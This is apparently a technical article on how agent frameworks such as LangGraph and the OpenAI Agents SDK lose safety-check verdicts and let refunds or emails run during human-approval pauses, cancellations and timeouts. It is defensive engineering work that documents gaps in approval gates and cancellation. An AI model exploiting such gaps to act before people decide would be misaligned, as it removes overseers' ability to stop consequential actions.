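The shop has already refunded order 5512, so `check_duplicate` sets `blocked` to `True`. The $80 refund is below the limit, so `check_amount` sets `blocked` back to `False`, and the shop pays again. Both functions are correct and would pass their own unit tests. If they had run in parallel, the run would have stopped with an error, so a developer who puts them in sequence to get rid of the error makes the graph less safe.

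A conditional edge after each check avoids this by routing a denied refund to `staff_review` before the next check can change the flag. Alternatively, each check can omit the field when it has no objection, since LangGraph keeps the current value of any field missing from an update.

Khan found a lost update of this kind in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. A user reported in May 2026 that the to-do list was visible while the agent worked but disappeared when the run finished. According to the project's regression test, the list was lost because a later node returned `todos=None`. The field had no reducer, so `None` replaced the list. Khan reproduced the fault with two to-do items, which vanished without a reducer but survived with the one that deer-flow's developers had written.

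That reducer then conflicted with a LangChain component in the same application, which also declares a field called `todos` but with an incompatible type, so the graph failed to build. Removing the reducer would bring back the original bug, so the two components need to share one definition. A safety check has the same problem if it stores its verdict in a field with a common name such as `status`, which a library may also write to. A lost denial would be harder to notice than a lost to-do list, because the user would see a refund that looks normal.

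Subgraphs can also cause unintended writes. Atomic Object warns that a subgraph outputs its entire state when it completes, including fields it never changed. If a subgraph starts with `blocked=False` and runs in parallel with the check, it may return that old value along with its results. This may explain a LangGraph issue that Khan cites, in which the concurrent-update error appeared even though the parallel subgraph had updated a different field.

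### Verdicts from earlier requests

A conversation with a customer can include several refund requests. LangGraph saves the state of a conversation under a thread ID and keeps it when new input arrives. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph merges the input into the saved state using the same reducers.

With `any_deny`, one rejected refund blocks every later refund in the thread, because nothing can turn "deny" back into "allow". Without a reducer, a refund can instead go through on an old verdict. An "allow" from Monday's request stays in the state, and if the check fails to write a verdict on Tuesday, `issue_refund` reads Monday's.

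Returning an empty list doesn't clear a field whose reducer appends, because it adds nothing and leaves the old verdicts in place. LangGraph's `Overwrite` wrapper bypasses the reducer, but it can also erase a denial that has just arrived. With an ordinary reducer, an `Overwrite` sets the field's value for the whole superstep, and LangGraph ignores other writes before or after it (Runkle, 2026, *fix(langgraph): align DeltaChannel overwrite semantics*). If a node that resets `verdict` runs in the same superstep as a reviewer that returns "deny", the denial is lost. Two overwrites of one field in a superstep raise an error, but a single one does not (LangChain, *Overwrite*).

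A safer design gives each reviewer its own field and ties each verdict to a request:

```python
def cleared(state):
    expected = {"request": state["request_id"], "verdict": "allow"}
    return all(
        state.get(field) == expected
        for field in ("order_verdict", "fraud_verdict")
    )
```

The application supplies a new `request_id` with every refund request, and `issue_refund` pays only if `cleared` returns `True`. The reviewers no longer write to the same field, so they need no reducer. An old approval or a missing verdict blocks the payment because neither matches the current `request_id`.

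Reducers can't help when two separate runs write to the same thread. A user reports in *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL* that two processes doing this split the saved state into diverging versions, though both exited normally and nothing appeared in the log. If a customer sends a request twice and two servers pick it up, the state one run uses may lack a denial that the other recorded.

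### Exceptions among parallel nodes

A check that raises an exception can affect a node in the same superstep, which a flag can't do. When one parallel node raises an exception, LangGraph discards that node's updates, tries to cancel the other running nodes and passes the exception on. (A pause for human approval is exempt and doesn't cancel them.)

In the forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a user called gui described a setup similar to OpenAI's parallel guardrail. A model checked for prompt injection while the main agent streamed its answer, and gui wanted to stop the agent as soon as the guardrail found a problem. The reply recommended raising an exception, which stops the rest of the answer but does not retract the text already streamed.

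When one node fails, how much of the other nodes' work LangGraph can cancel depends on how the application starts the graph. In *Parallel Nodes*, carmine-sacco reported that one node kept working after another had failed, despite having read that LangGraph cancels the other nodes by default. A reply explained that the synchronous method, `invoke()`, runs nodes in threads, and Python can't cancel a thread's work once it has started. The asynchronous method, `ainvoke()`, runs nodes as tasks that Python can interrupt at their next `await`, a point where the code waits for something else.

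In the following example, `check_refund` raises `RefundBlocked` after 200 ms, and `issue_refund` would send the payment request at 500 ms (the timings are invented):

| Time | With `invoke()` | With `ainvoke()` |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | The check fails, but the refund's thread continues | The check fails, and LangGraph cancels the refund at its next `await` |
| 500 ms | The payment goes out | No payment |
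| Afterwards | The application receives `RefundBlocked` | The application receives `RefundBlocked` |

According to the reply, the surviving thread runs in the background after the graph has stopped waiting. *BackgroundExecutor*, LangChain's reference page for the component that manages these threads, specifies that on shutdown the component cancels tasks that haven't started, waits for the rest to finish and then raises the exception. The exception from the check that rejected the refund therefore probably reaches the application only after the payment has gone out.

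LangChain's *AsyncBackgroundExecutor* can also cancel running tasks. But if the refund node has already sent its request to the payment provider, cancelling the node only ends its wait for a reply, and the provider may still pay the refund.

A retry policy on the check gives the refund more time to complete, because LangGraph cancels the other nodes only after the retries run out. With the default delays, a check that keeps raising `RefundBlocked` postpones the cancellation by about a second and a half, which is long enough for many payments to go through.

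LlamaIndex Workflows also cancels other running steps when one step ends the run. According to a commit message on Coveralls, a site that tracks test coverage, an internal redesign in version 2.14.0 slowed this cancellation, and a later fix restored the old timing. A check that relied on the cancellation could have become less effective after an upgrade, with no change to the application's own code.

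This matters only when the check and the action overlap. With an edge from `check_refund` to `issue_refund`, an exception in the check occurs before `issue_refund` starts, so there is nothing to cancel.

### What LangGraph keeps after a failure

LangChain's older guide calls a superstep "transactional". If one parallel node raises an exception, LangGraph applies none of the updates from that superstep. A failed database transaction normally changes nothing, but this guarantee covers only the graph's state, and LangChain notes that it excludes payments and emails.

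If `issue_refund` pays the customer and returns `refunded=True`, but `check_refund` then fails, the state has no record of the refund. An application that reads the state would tell the customer that no money was sent. LangChain advises developers to treat the outcome as unknown in such cases, and to check with the payment provider before retrying or compensating.

With a checkpointer, LangGraph keeps the successful node's result as a "pending write" for the unfinished superstep. If the application resumes with `invoke(None, config)`, LangGraph reruns only the failed check, then applies both nodes' updates together. The refund then appears in the state, and the customer doesn't get paid twice.

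This protects the shop only if the application resumes the run. If it submits the customer's message again as new input, LangGraph starts from the beginning of the graph and calls `issue_refund` a second time. Without a checkpointer, there is no pending write to recover. A stable idempotency key prevents a duplicate refund in both cases, as long as the payment provider honours it.

Resuming also can't make the check stop the refund. If the payment records come back online and the rerun check returns "deny", the final state will contain a denial for a refund that the shop has already paid.

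### How often these conflicts occur

Khan searched GitHub for issues and pull requests containing either of two strings from LangGraph's concurrent-update error. The matches came from 44 repositories, 34 of which belonged to third parties, including deer-flow, Flowise and CopilotKit.

Khan presents the 34 repositories as evidence that the conflict occurs in real projects, and warns against reading the number as a rate. The count doesn't show how many LangGraph projects never hit the error, or how often it occurs in those that do. It also leaves out silent overwrites, which produce no message to search for, so it covers only cases in which LangGraph detected the conflict and stopped. A mention of the error doesn't imply that the field held a safety check's verdict.

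Khan also examined sixteen common ways of arranging several agents for supersteps in which one agent reads a field that another writes. Six had this structure, including hierarchical teams and swarms. When Khan ran those six with truly parallel agents, each produced a stale result in all 20 runs with each of three language models. The arrangements without the structure never did. A check that runs alongside the action it is meant to stop has the same structure, so a developer can find the problem by reading the graph.

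Khan found no stale results of this kind in 600 traces from a public collection of multi-agent failures, which puts the rate in that sample below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But few of the traces had the structure needed for a stale result to occur, because many multi-agent systems pass messages instead of sharing fields. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in LangGraph applications that keep a verdict in shared state.

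Letta, another agent framework, has the same problem as LangGraph. It lets several agents share a block of memory, and its documentation warns that simultaneous edits can lose updates. Khan asked four agents to each add a step to a shared plan at the same time, and repeated this for six rounds. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error, as expected if only the last write in each round survived. The documentation recommends giving each agent its own section of the block, much like giving each reviewer its own field.

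## Approval pauses that stop only one branch

When a LangGraph node pauses to ask a person for approval, LangGraph lets the other nodes in the superstep finish, whereas it tries to cancel them if a node raises an exception. If one of the other nodes pays a refund, it does so before the person has answered. Khan found this problem, called the sibling leak, in every tested framework that can ask for approval before an action.

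### What people expect of an approval gate

Khan sets out the expectation as a short list of rules, two of which concern approvals:

- **B1 (approval):** no gated side effect happens between the pause and the decision.
- **B2 (rejection):** a rejected side effect never happens.

B1 has no time limit, so it must hold whether the reviewer takes two seconds or a week. Neither rule requires anyone to decide, so a run can wait forever without breaking either. Both also allow other work to continue, so an agent may keep reading order records while a refund waits for approval.

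Vendor documentation encourages people to expect an approval pause to stop every branch, though no vendor explicitly promises this. LangChain describes interrupts as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points" and says the graph then "waits indefinitely" for an answer. Its examples of actions that might need approval include an API call and a database change. OpenAI recommends approvals for a use case that begins "Pause before side effects", and says "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Khan takes "graph execution" to mean the whole graph, and found no framework documentation stating that parallel side effects go ahead during an approval pause.

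Experienced users describe the pause in similar terms. In *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked how to make one part of a LangGraph workflow wait for a long computing job while the rest continued. The user dariel.datoon replied that `interrupt()` pauses a whole run, so developers can't pause one node while the others continue. A developer who took that literally would expect a refund elsewhere in the run to wait too.

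### A refund that leaves during the pause

Suppose the shop wants a member of staff to approve every refund, and the developer puts the question in its own node:

```python
def ask_staff(state):
    interrupt(f"Refund ${state['amount']}?")

def issue_refund(state):
    payments.refund(state["order_id"], state["amount"])

builder.add_edge(START, "ask_staff")
builder.add_edge(START, "issue_refund")
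```

The application resumes the run if staff approve and abandons it if they reject. This design would work if an interrupt held back everything else in the graph. But both nodes start in the same superstep, and the run goes like this (the timings are invented):

| Time | `ask_staff` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts | Starts |
| 5 ms | Calls `interrupt()` | Still preparing the payment |
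| 400 ms | Waiting | The payment goes out |
| 410 ms | The application receives the question | Finished |
| 2 minutes | A member of staff clicks "reject" | Nothing left to stop |

The reviewer first sees "Refund $80?" after the shop has paid the $80. The question looks the same as it would have before the payment, and the shop's records will show a rejected refund.

A more careful developer can still let a smaller side effect happen before approval. Suppose `issue_refund` waits for the staff's answer, but a `send_confirmation` node runs in parallel with `ask_staff`. The customer gets an email promising $80 while staff are still deciding. If they reject the refund, the shop has to retract the promise or pay anyway.

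### Why the other node keeps running

LangGraph's Python runner cancels neighbouring nodes after a failure, but it explicitly excludes interrupts from that logic, even though `interrupt()` works by raising an exception, as explained in the reply to gui.

The JavaScript edition makes the same distinction. In LangChain's source code, an ordinary error triggers an abort signal for the other nodes. An interrupt only sets a variable, and the runner waits for the remaining nodes to finish before raising the interrupt to the application. If one of those nodes fails in the meantime and has no error handler, the application receives that error instead of the interrupt.

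The JavaScript runner can even start a refund after another node has asked for approval, if the developer limits how many nodes run at once. For example, if the limit is two and the refund node is third in line, it can start when one of the first two pauses for approval, because the pause frees a place.

There is good reason not to treat a pause as a failure, because cancelling a half-finished node when another branch pauses for approval would waste its work, and rerunning it later could repeat its side effects. Cancellation wouldn't reliably stop the refund anyway. A payment that took 3 ms would finish before the interrupt at 5 ms, and with `invoke()`, Python can't stop a thread that is already running, as carmine-sacco discovered. The payment has to start after the approval decision for that decision to be respected.

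A fast reviewer can't prevent the leak either, because the reviewer gets the question only after the superstep ends. In every leak Khan recorded, the side effect finished before control returned to any program that could pass on the reviewer's answer. A slower payment service wouldn't help, because if the refund took a minute, the reviewer would get the question after that minute.

Khan also ran the LangGraph test twenty times at each of five delays before the answer, ranging from zero to two seconds. The action took effect during the pause in all 100 runs. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached a local server 512 ms before the rejection, confirming that the effect had left the program. The length of that gap only reflects how long the script waited before rejecting.

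Another reply to MSJavaScript independently supports this. Its author checked LangGraph's saved state for a pending question 50, 150 and 250 ms into a run and found none. The question appeared only after the call that started the run had returned.

### Testing frameworks without a model

Khan used small programs called probes to test whether the same thing happens elsewhere. Each probe contains an approval gate and an action that can run in parallel with it. The action adds a line to a log instead of moving money, so the log shows whether the action happened before the decision. Before running any probes, Khan defined a violation as the action taking effect while the run is waiting for approval.

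The probe doesn't use a language model. The nodes are ordinary functions. For the OpenAI Agents SDK, where a step is a model's turn, the probe supplies a scripted turn with two tool calls. This makes the result repeatable and separates how the framework handles a plan from how often a model would propose one.

The frameworks cover four ways of running work in parallel, and Khan pinned the version of each:

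| Framework | Version tested | What runs beside the gate | Did the action run during the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 1.2.7 | A node in the same superstep | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | `llama-index-core` 0.14.23 | A step started by another event | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 1.10.0 | Another receiver of a message sent to several | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.17.7 | Another tool call in the same model turn | Yes |
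| LangGraph.js | 1.4.7 | A node in the same superstep | Yes |
| CrewAI | 1.15.1 | The release has no gate before an action | Not counted |

CrewAI's human-input feature collects feedback after a tool has run, so a person can comment on a refund but can't prevent it. Khan leaves CrewAI out of the count because there is no approval pause for an action to bypass.

Approval pauses therefore fail in all five frameworks. Khan's abstract says the expected contract holds in none of six frameworks, but that figure also counts failures in cancelling and timing out a run. LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph, so the five frameworks represent four independent designs.

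Khan lists a second violation in the same five frameworks, in which a rejection comes too late to prevent the action. This follows from the leak, so it isn't separate evidence. A rejection can't stop the refund if it already went out during the pause.

Each result held in at least three computing environments, and the LangGraph result also held in an adjacent release. These probes show that the leak can happen and how, but not how often it happens in practice. They also don't cover hosted agent services, whose internals Khan couldn't instrument.

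### Actions beside the gate and behind it

Khan gives the example of an operator who requires approval before a refund and assumes that the refund will wait. In the OpenAI SDK, the refund does wait if the developer has marked `issue_refund` as needing approval, but a different tool call in the same turn can still run before anyone approves the refund.

If the model requests `issue_refund`, which needs approval, and `send_confirmation`, which doesn't, the SDK holds the refund and sends the email. Whether this violates B1 depends on what "gated" covers. The developer never put a gate on the email, so on a narrow reading the SDK behaved as configured. On Khan's reading, the email should have waited because it was a customer-facing action in a paused run.

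The broader reading, that an approval pause stops every branch, is more convincing for LangGraph. Developers call `interrupt()` inside a node instead of attaching it to an action, and the documentation describes it as pausing the graph. They have less reason to suspect that a refund in a parallel branch isn't covered by the pause, and the refund node has no approval setting for them to check.

For the OpenAI SDK, the finding is better understood as a warning about failing to mark every tool that needs approval, because an unmarked action can be just as costly. A shop might require approval for `issue_refund` but not for a tool that grants store credit. If a model calls both tools in one turn, the customer will get $80 of credit while staff consider the refund.

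### A thousand random graphs

Hand-written probes might happen to use an unusual arrangement, so Khan also generated 1,000 random graphs and ran them on LangGraph. Each had three to eight nodes, with one approval gate at a random position and one to three nodes with side effects. The remaining nodes only read data. Before each run, Khan classified every side effect by its position relative to the gate:

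| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the gate's superstep | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later superstep | 0 of 331 |
| Downstream of the gate | 0 of 363 |

The pattern held in every row. When a node pauses for approval, LangGraph finishes the current superstep but doesn't start the next one, so the shape of the rest of the graph makes no difference. A developer can predict from the edges whether an action will run before approval.

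The later reply to MSJavaScript reports the same boundary in LangGraph 1.2.9, two patch releases after the version Khan tested. A node called `c1` ran alongside a paused node, but `c2`, which followed `c1` on the same branch, didn't run until the pause ended.

That last step shows a limit of the table's middle row. An action in a later superstep waits for an answer, but it doesn't depend on what the answer is. In LangChain's pattern for approvals, the application resumes the graph with `True` to approve or `False` to reject, and either value ends the pause. If `send_confirmation` is one superstep later on another branch, it waits while staff decide, but the email goes out even if they reject the refund. This arrangement satisfies B1 for the email but gives staff no way to stop it.

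The bottom row also needs a qualification, because no node in Khan's random graphs had more than one incoming edge. Real graphs often do, and then an action can be downstream of the gate and still leak:

```python
builder.add_edge(START, "read_request")
builder.add_edge("read_request", "ask_staff")
builder.add_edge("ask_staff", "issue_refund")

builder.add_edge(START, "check_order")
builder.add_edge("check_order", "issue_refund")
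```

In the first superstep, `read_request` and `check_order` run. In the second, `read_request` triggers `ask_staff`, and `check_order` triggers `issue_refund`. The refund goes out without waiting for the staff's answer, even though the graph has an edge from `ask_staff` to `issue_refund`. A single incoming edge is enough to start a node, so an approval gate controls an action only if no other route reaches the action first.

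### Putting the action behind the gate

An action that needs approval should be reachable only through the gate, and only when the answer is yes. Everything else in the gate's superstep should be harmless if the answer turns out to be no. In LangGraph, the shop can write this as:

```python
def ask_staff(state):
    approved = interrupt(f"Refund ${state['amount']}?")
    return Command(
        goto="issue_refund" if approved is True else "refuse_refund"
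    )

builder.add_edge(START, "ask_staff")
```

No fixed edge leads to `issue_refund`, so it can't start until `ask_staff` has received an answer, and if the answer is a rejection, the run goes elsewhere. The developer could also put `interrupt()` inside `issue_refund`, above the line that issues the payment.

LangChain recommends placing side effects after an interrupt, or in separate nodes where possible, so that they don't repeat when a run resumes. A developer who follows the second suggestion by moving the payment to a separate node still creates a sibling leak if that node starts from the same point as the approval question. The payment node also needs to come after the approval gate.

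To review an existing graph, a developer can find each node that calls `interrupt()`, list the other nodes that could run in the same superstep, and check whether any of those nodes have side effects. The search needs to include interrupts inside tools, since these pause the node that called the tool.

Even with the right edges, a long pause can also leave an earlier check days out of date. For example, a colleague may refund the same order by phone while the approval is pending. LangChain advises rereading outside information, such as prices or stock levels, before acting on an approval. For the shop, that means running `check_refund` between the approval and the payment.

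The OpenAI SDK has no edges between tool calls, so the developer has to use the approval setting on each tool. Requiring approval for both `issue_refund` and `send_confirmation` pauses both, but staff then have to make two decisions and could approve the email while rejecting the refund. It is simpler to have `issue_refund` send the email after the payment succeeds, so that one approval covers both actions.

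In LlamaIndex Workflows and Microsoft Agent Framework, a developer can do the equivalent by starting the payment from the event or message that carries the approval. Khan tested random graphs only on LangGraph, so the finding that later steps wait may not apply to these two frameworks. Without a similar test of them, developers shouldn't count on an unrelated branch stopping at a convenient point.

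### Whether this is a bug

Khan lets the maintainers decide whether the leak is a defect, and they could reasonably call it intended. Running independent branches at the same time is a main purpose of these frameworks, and a branch that only reads data doesn't need to wait for a manager's approval.

Some users want approval pauses to stop less than they do now. MSJavaScript wanted post-processing to continue while other jobs were running. In *How to handle async manager approval (HITL) while still allowing user interaction*, a developer needed a manager to approve large offers but wanted the customer to keep chatting in the meantime. LangGraph's pause lets the current superstep finish and then holds everything after it, so it blocks work these users want to continue but can fail to stop a refund in the current superstep.

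Khan's argument doesn't require all branches to stop. It starts from two assumptions: parallel branches can take effect independently, and a gate suspends only its own branch. When a gate and a side effect then share a step, Khan identifies three possible designs:

1. The framework makes every side effect in the step wait for the gate, which gives up parallelism for those actions.
2. Some side effects happen during the pause.
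3. Each side effect goes to a separate component, which holds it until there is a decision.

All five frameworks with a gate take the second option. An edge from the gate to the refund is a manual version of the first option, limited to a single action. The third option would let reading and planning continue while payments wait. Khan built a component for this outside the frameworks, but a framework could include one.

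It would be easier to argue that the behaviour is intended if the documentation described it. Khan ran the same test on Temporal, a system for running long business processes reliably, and an action in a branch parallel to the approval wait also went ahead. Khan doesn't count this as a mismatch, because Temporal's documentation never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

LangChain already explains the equivalent rule for graceful shutdowns in LangGraph, which a developer might request before a server restarts. It states that a node already running will finish and that the request takes effect at the next superstep. A similar sentence in the guide to interrupts would correct the expectation without changing any code, though it wouldn't protect graphs that developers have already built.

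Public bug reports don't show how much harm the leak has done. Khan found five reports about parallel interrupts in LangGraph, but they concern how the framework matches answers to questions. In one, which a maintainer filed, a node with two pending questions runs again after a person has answered only one. None describes an action taking effect while someone was deciding. That may be because models usually propose consequential actions one at a time, or because people don't recognise the leak. Someone who rejects a refund and later finds it went out might well blame the payment service.

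### Changes since the July 2026 measurements

LangGraph's behaviour was the same in version 1.2.9, according to the reply to MSJavaScript. In November 2026, LangChain's guide still described an interrupt as pausing graph execution and still didn't mention side effects in parallel nodes. It does explain how to match each answer to the right question when parallel branches each ask one. OpenAI's guide still described the run as pausing until someone approves or rejects the action.

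LangGraph has since gained a feature that helps with a different failure of B2. By default, LangGraph passes the reviewer's answer to the node without checking its type. Suppose the application sends the word `"reject"` instead of `False`, and the node contains this code:

```python
if interrupt("Refund $80?"):
    payments.refund(state["order_id"], 80)
```

Python treats any non-empty string as true, so the shop pays the refund its staff rejected. The comparison `approved is True` in the earlier example prevents this.

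From version 1.2.12, a developer can also give `interrupt()` a `response_schema` that describes the expected answer. If the schema is a Python type with a true-or-false field for the approval, LangGraph raises an error when that field contains `"reject"`, and the application can send a corrected answer. The schema can also be a plain JSON Schema dictionary, but LangGraph only passes the dictionary to the program that displays the question and doesn't check answers against it. A developer who uses a dictionary could wrongly believe that LangGraph validates the answers.

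## Resuming, cancelling and timing out a run

An approval gate in the right place keeps the refund waiting for an answer. But the run then has to resume, and while the refund tool is working, a member of staff may cancel the run or a time limit may expire. Khan has two more rules for these situations:

- **B3 (resuming):** each side effect happens at most once.
- **B4 (cancelling and timing out):** once the caller has learned that the run stopped, no further side effect happens.

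Khan tested both rules with the same kind of model-free probes as the approval pauses:

| Framework | Resuming: effect placed before the pause | Cancelling: tool on a worker thread | Cancelling: asynchronous tool | Timing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Happens twice | Finishes anyway | Stops | Effect lands after the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Happens twice | Not applicable | Finishes anyway | Effect lands after the timeout |
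| LlamaIndex Workflows | Happens once | Finishes anyway | No result | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Happens once | Finishes anyway | Stops | Effect lands after the timeout |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Happens once | Finishes anyway | Stops | Asynchronous tools stop, and the SDK refuses a limit on synchronous ones |
| CrewAI | No result | Finishes anyway | No result | The error arrives after the effect |

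Khan ranks these failures below the sibling leak. A repeated effect is harmless if the tool is idempotent, meaning that running it again changes nothing. A failed cancellation or timeout affects only the action in progress, though for the shop that action may be the refund.

### Effects that repeat after approval

Suppose the shop always refunds the delivery charge on broken goods and needs approval only for the price of the item. The developer puts both payments in one node:

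```python
def refund_order(state):
    payments.refund(state["order_id"], 6)    # delivery charge
    if interrupt("Refund $80 for the kettle?") is True:
        payments.refund(state["order_id"], 80)
```

The shop pays $6, the run pauses, and staff approve the refund. LangGraph then runs `refund_order` again from its first line, so the customer gets another $6 before `interrupt()` returns their answer and the shop pays the $80. If staff reject the refund and the application resumes the run with `False`, the customer still gets the extra $6.

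LangGraph restarts the node because it saves state between supersteps, not partway through a function. LangChain documents the restart for both Python (in *Interrupts*) and JavaScript. In Khan's thousand random graphs, the node with the approval gate ran again every time, while effects in nodes that had already finished happened exactly once. Moving the delivery refund into its own node, before the approval node, therefore prevents it from being repeated.

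A node can also restart even if it contains no interrupt itself. According to LangChain, if a node calls a subgraph as a function and the subgraph pauses, both the parent node and the paused node start again from the beginning when the run resumes. If the parent node made a payment before calling the subgraph, it would make that payment again.

Asking again in a loop inside one node causes even more repeats. Suppose the node emails a manager before each question, and the manager's first two answers are invalid. The node runs four times, sending one, two, three and three emails, for a total of nine instead of three. LangChain recommends asking once per node and using a conditional edge to return to the node after an invalid answer.

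The restart can also send an answer to the wrong question. This node asks an extra question about flagged orders:

```python
def approve_refund(state):
    if payment_records.is_flagged(state["order_id"]):
        interrupt("This order is flagged. Have you read the notes?")
    if interrupt("Refund $80?") is True:
        payments.refund(state["order_id"], 80)
```

Suppose a node asks staff a question about the notes only if a flag is set, and then asks "Refund $80?". A staff member answers `True` to the question about the notes, but a colleague removes the flag before the run resumes. The restarted node skips that question, so the first `interrupt()` it reaches is "Refund $80?". LangGraph matches answers to questions by position, so it supplies the saved `True`, and the shop pays the refund without anyone seeing the refund question. For this reason, LangChain warns against skipping interrupts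 conditionally. Reading the flag in an earlier node and saving it in the state would keep the questions in the same order on each pass.

In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a forum user objected to the recommended practice of splitting a node so that the work before a pause runs only once. The user had found an internal flag that is true when a run resumes, but the flag is also true when a retry policy reruns a node. Code that uses the flag to skip a payment on resume could therefore also skip retrying a payment that had failed.

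LangGraph also has tasks, which save the result of work inside a node so that a restarted node can skip it. In *LangGraph HITL*, anton describes losing three days because this worked locally but not on LangGraph's API server. The server supplied the checkpointer at run time, but the tasks checked for one set when the graph was compiled. They found none and ran again without an error. anton's solution was also to use separate nodes.

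The other three frameworks with results avoid the repeat by keeping completed work. The OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework store finished results in the data they use to resume. Microsoft's framework avoided the repeat even when a new process restored the run. LlamaIndex Workflows restores its progress from a saved context, but Khan's result for it covers a completed step, so it doesn't establish what happens to an effect when a step stops halfway. CrewAI has no result because it can't save the state of a crew that has tools.

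The documentation for Strands Agents, a framework Khan didn't test, describes a restart similar to LangGraph's, in which a paused tool or hook runs again on resume.

### Idempotency keys

A payment that has to stay in a node that may restart needs an idempotency key, just as it does with retries. A developer might generate the key like this:

```python
def refund_order(state):
    key = str(uuid4())
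    payments.refund(state["order_id"], 6, key=key)
    approved = interrupt("Refund $80 for the kettle?")
    return {"delivery_key": key, "approved": approved}
```

`uuid4()` produces a new random label each time it runs:

| Pass | Key sent to the provider | Key saved in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | K1 | None, because the node hasn't returned |
| After the answer | K2 | K2, once the node returns |

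The provider receives two different keys, so it pays both refunds. LangChain warns that a crash can cause the same fault, but an approval pause causes it every time the run resumes.

The fix is the same as for retries, which is to build the key from data that the graph saved before the node started:

```python
key = f"delivery:{state['request_id']}"
```

Each payment needs its own key. If the $6 and $80 refunds shared one, the provider could treat the second as a repeat and ignore it. Using only the order number as the key may cause the same problem, since an order with several items can have more than one legitimate refund. The developer should also check how long the provider stores keys, because a refund may wait days for approval.

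If there is no suitable identifier, LangChain suggests generating a random key in a separate node that finishes before the payment node starts. Its sample reuses any key already in the state:

```javascript
return { paymentKey: state.paymentKey ?? randomUUID() };
```

This works for one payment per thread, but LangGraph keeps a conversation's state between requests. If the customer later asks for a refund on another order, the sample reuses the old key. The provider may then ignore the new refund while the graph records it as paid. The developer has to clear the key for each new request or store it with a request ID.

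The separate node protects against a crash only if LangGraph has saved its result before the payment starts. LangChain recommends the `sync` durability setting for this, but Khan reported a fault in it on LangGraph's issue tracker. When a node finishes, LangGraph hands the node's results and the next checkpoint to a pool of threads, which may save either one first. After a crash at the same point, one machine reran the completed node and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate effect, and three pull requests propose a fix. A key saved in an earlier superstep should still prevent a second payment, because the repeated node would send the same key.

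### Cancelling a run while a tool is working

Suppose a member of staff realises that a refund request is fraudulent and presses "cancel". The refund tool is already running and is looking up the customer's history before it pays (the timings are invented):

| Time | Application | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Waiting for the run | Starts the lookup |
| 200 ms | Staff cancel, and the application learns that the run has stopped | Still waiting for the lookup |
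| 500 ms | Shows "cancelled" | Sends the payment |

Khan calls this a cancellation orphan. It happened in all five Python frameworks when the tool was an ordinary function on a worker thread. Frameworks use worker threads so that one slow function doesn't hold up everything else. Cancelling the run ends the wait for the thread, but the thread keeps running, as it can when a parallel LangGraph node fails. LlamaIndex's `cancel_run` method doesn't stop the thread either, because it raises an exception inside the workflow, not in the thread.

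The result changes if the developer writes the tool as a coroutine, a function that can pause at each `await` and let other code run:

```python
async def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    await check_history(order_id)
    await payments.refund_async(order_id, amount)
```

When staff cancel during the lookup, Python raises an exception inside the coroutine at the first `await`, so the code never reaches the payment line. Khan found that asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

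In JavaScript, the same function keeps running after a cancellation. An `async` function returns a promise, a placeholder for a result that isn't ready yet. Outside code can't interrupt the function and can only send an `AbortSignal`, a notification that the function has to check for. In Khan's test, LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation, but the function's effect still occurred.

Cancellation therefore depends on details that a developer may change for other reasons. If a developer replaces the payment library with one that has no asynchronous calls, or ports the agent to JavaScript, the "cancel" button may stop preventing refunds even though nobody has changed the button's code.

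In JavaScript, the tool can check the signal immediately before the payment:

```javascript
async function issueRefund(orderId, amount, signal) {
  await checkHistory(orderId);
  signal.throwIfAborted();
  await payments.refund(orderId, amount);
}
```

A Python tool on a worker thread can check a shared flag at the same point. In the example above, either check would stop the refund, because staff cancelled 300 ms before the payment. Neither check can cancel a request the tool has already sent.

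A cancel request may also never reach the agent. In *How to cancel a run correct !!*, a user found that calling `stream.stop()` in a web page disconnected the page but left the LangGraph agent running on the server. *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents* asks how a user's cancellation could reach the deepest of three levels of agents running as separate services. An agent that never receives the request can keep calling tools, so the damage can extend beyond the action in progress.

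Resuming a cancelled run can pay a refund twice. According to a reply in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, cancelling a LangGraph node halfway loses its unsaved updates, and LangGraph runs the node again on resume. If the first attempt's thread kept running and paid the refund, the state has no record of the payment, so the new attempt pays again. The stable idempotency key also prevents this duplicate payment.

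*Run Control*, from the agent framework Agno, warns that a run may finish before a cancellation takes effect, and that its sample code can report an error as a successful cancellation. It tells developers to distinguish the events for completed, cancelled and failed runs. For a refund, the application should also check the outcome with the payment provider before telling staff that the money stayed in the account.

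### Four kinds of timeout

A timeout often works by cancelling the run when a clock reaches its limit, so it can fail in the same way. Suppose the limit is 30 seconds, but the payment service is slow and the refund would go through after 40. Khan found four outcomes:

| Outcome | Where Khan found it | At 30 seconds | At 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect lands late | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework | The application gets a timeout error | The refund goes through |
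| The tool stops | LlamaIndex Workflows, and asynchronous tools in the OpenAI Agents SDK | The application gets a timeout error | No refund |
| The framework refuses the setting | Synchronous tools in the OpenAI Agents SDK | The run never started | No refund |
| The error arrives late | CrewAI | The application is still waiting | The refund goes through, then the application gets a timeout error |

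The tested releases of LangGraph in Python and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout setting for a whole run, so Khan used a deadline in the surrounding Python code. Those two results describe a common way to limit a run, not a broken feature.

The OpenAI SDK's refusal is the most useful response to a tool it can't stop, because the developer gets an error when defining the tool, before a customer asks for a refund. But changing `def` to `async def` isn't enough if the function still makes a blocking payment call. The SDK would presumably accept the new definition, but Python can't interrupt a blocking call inside a coroutine, because the call contains no `await`.

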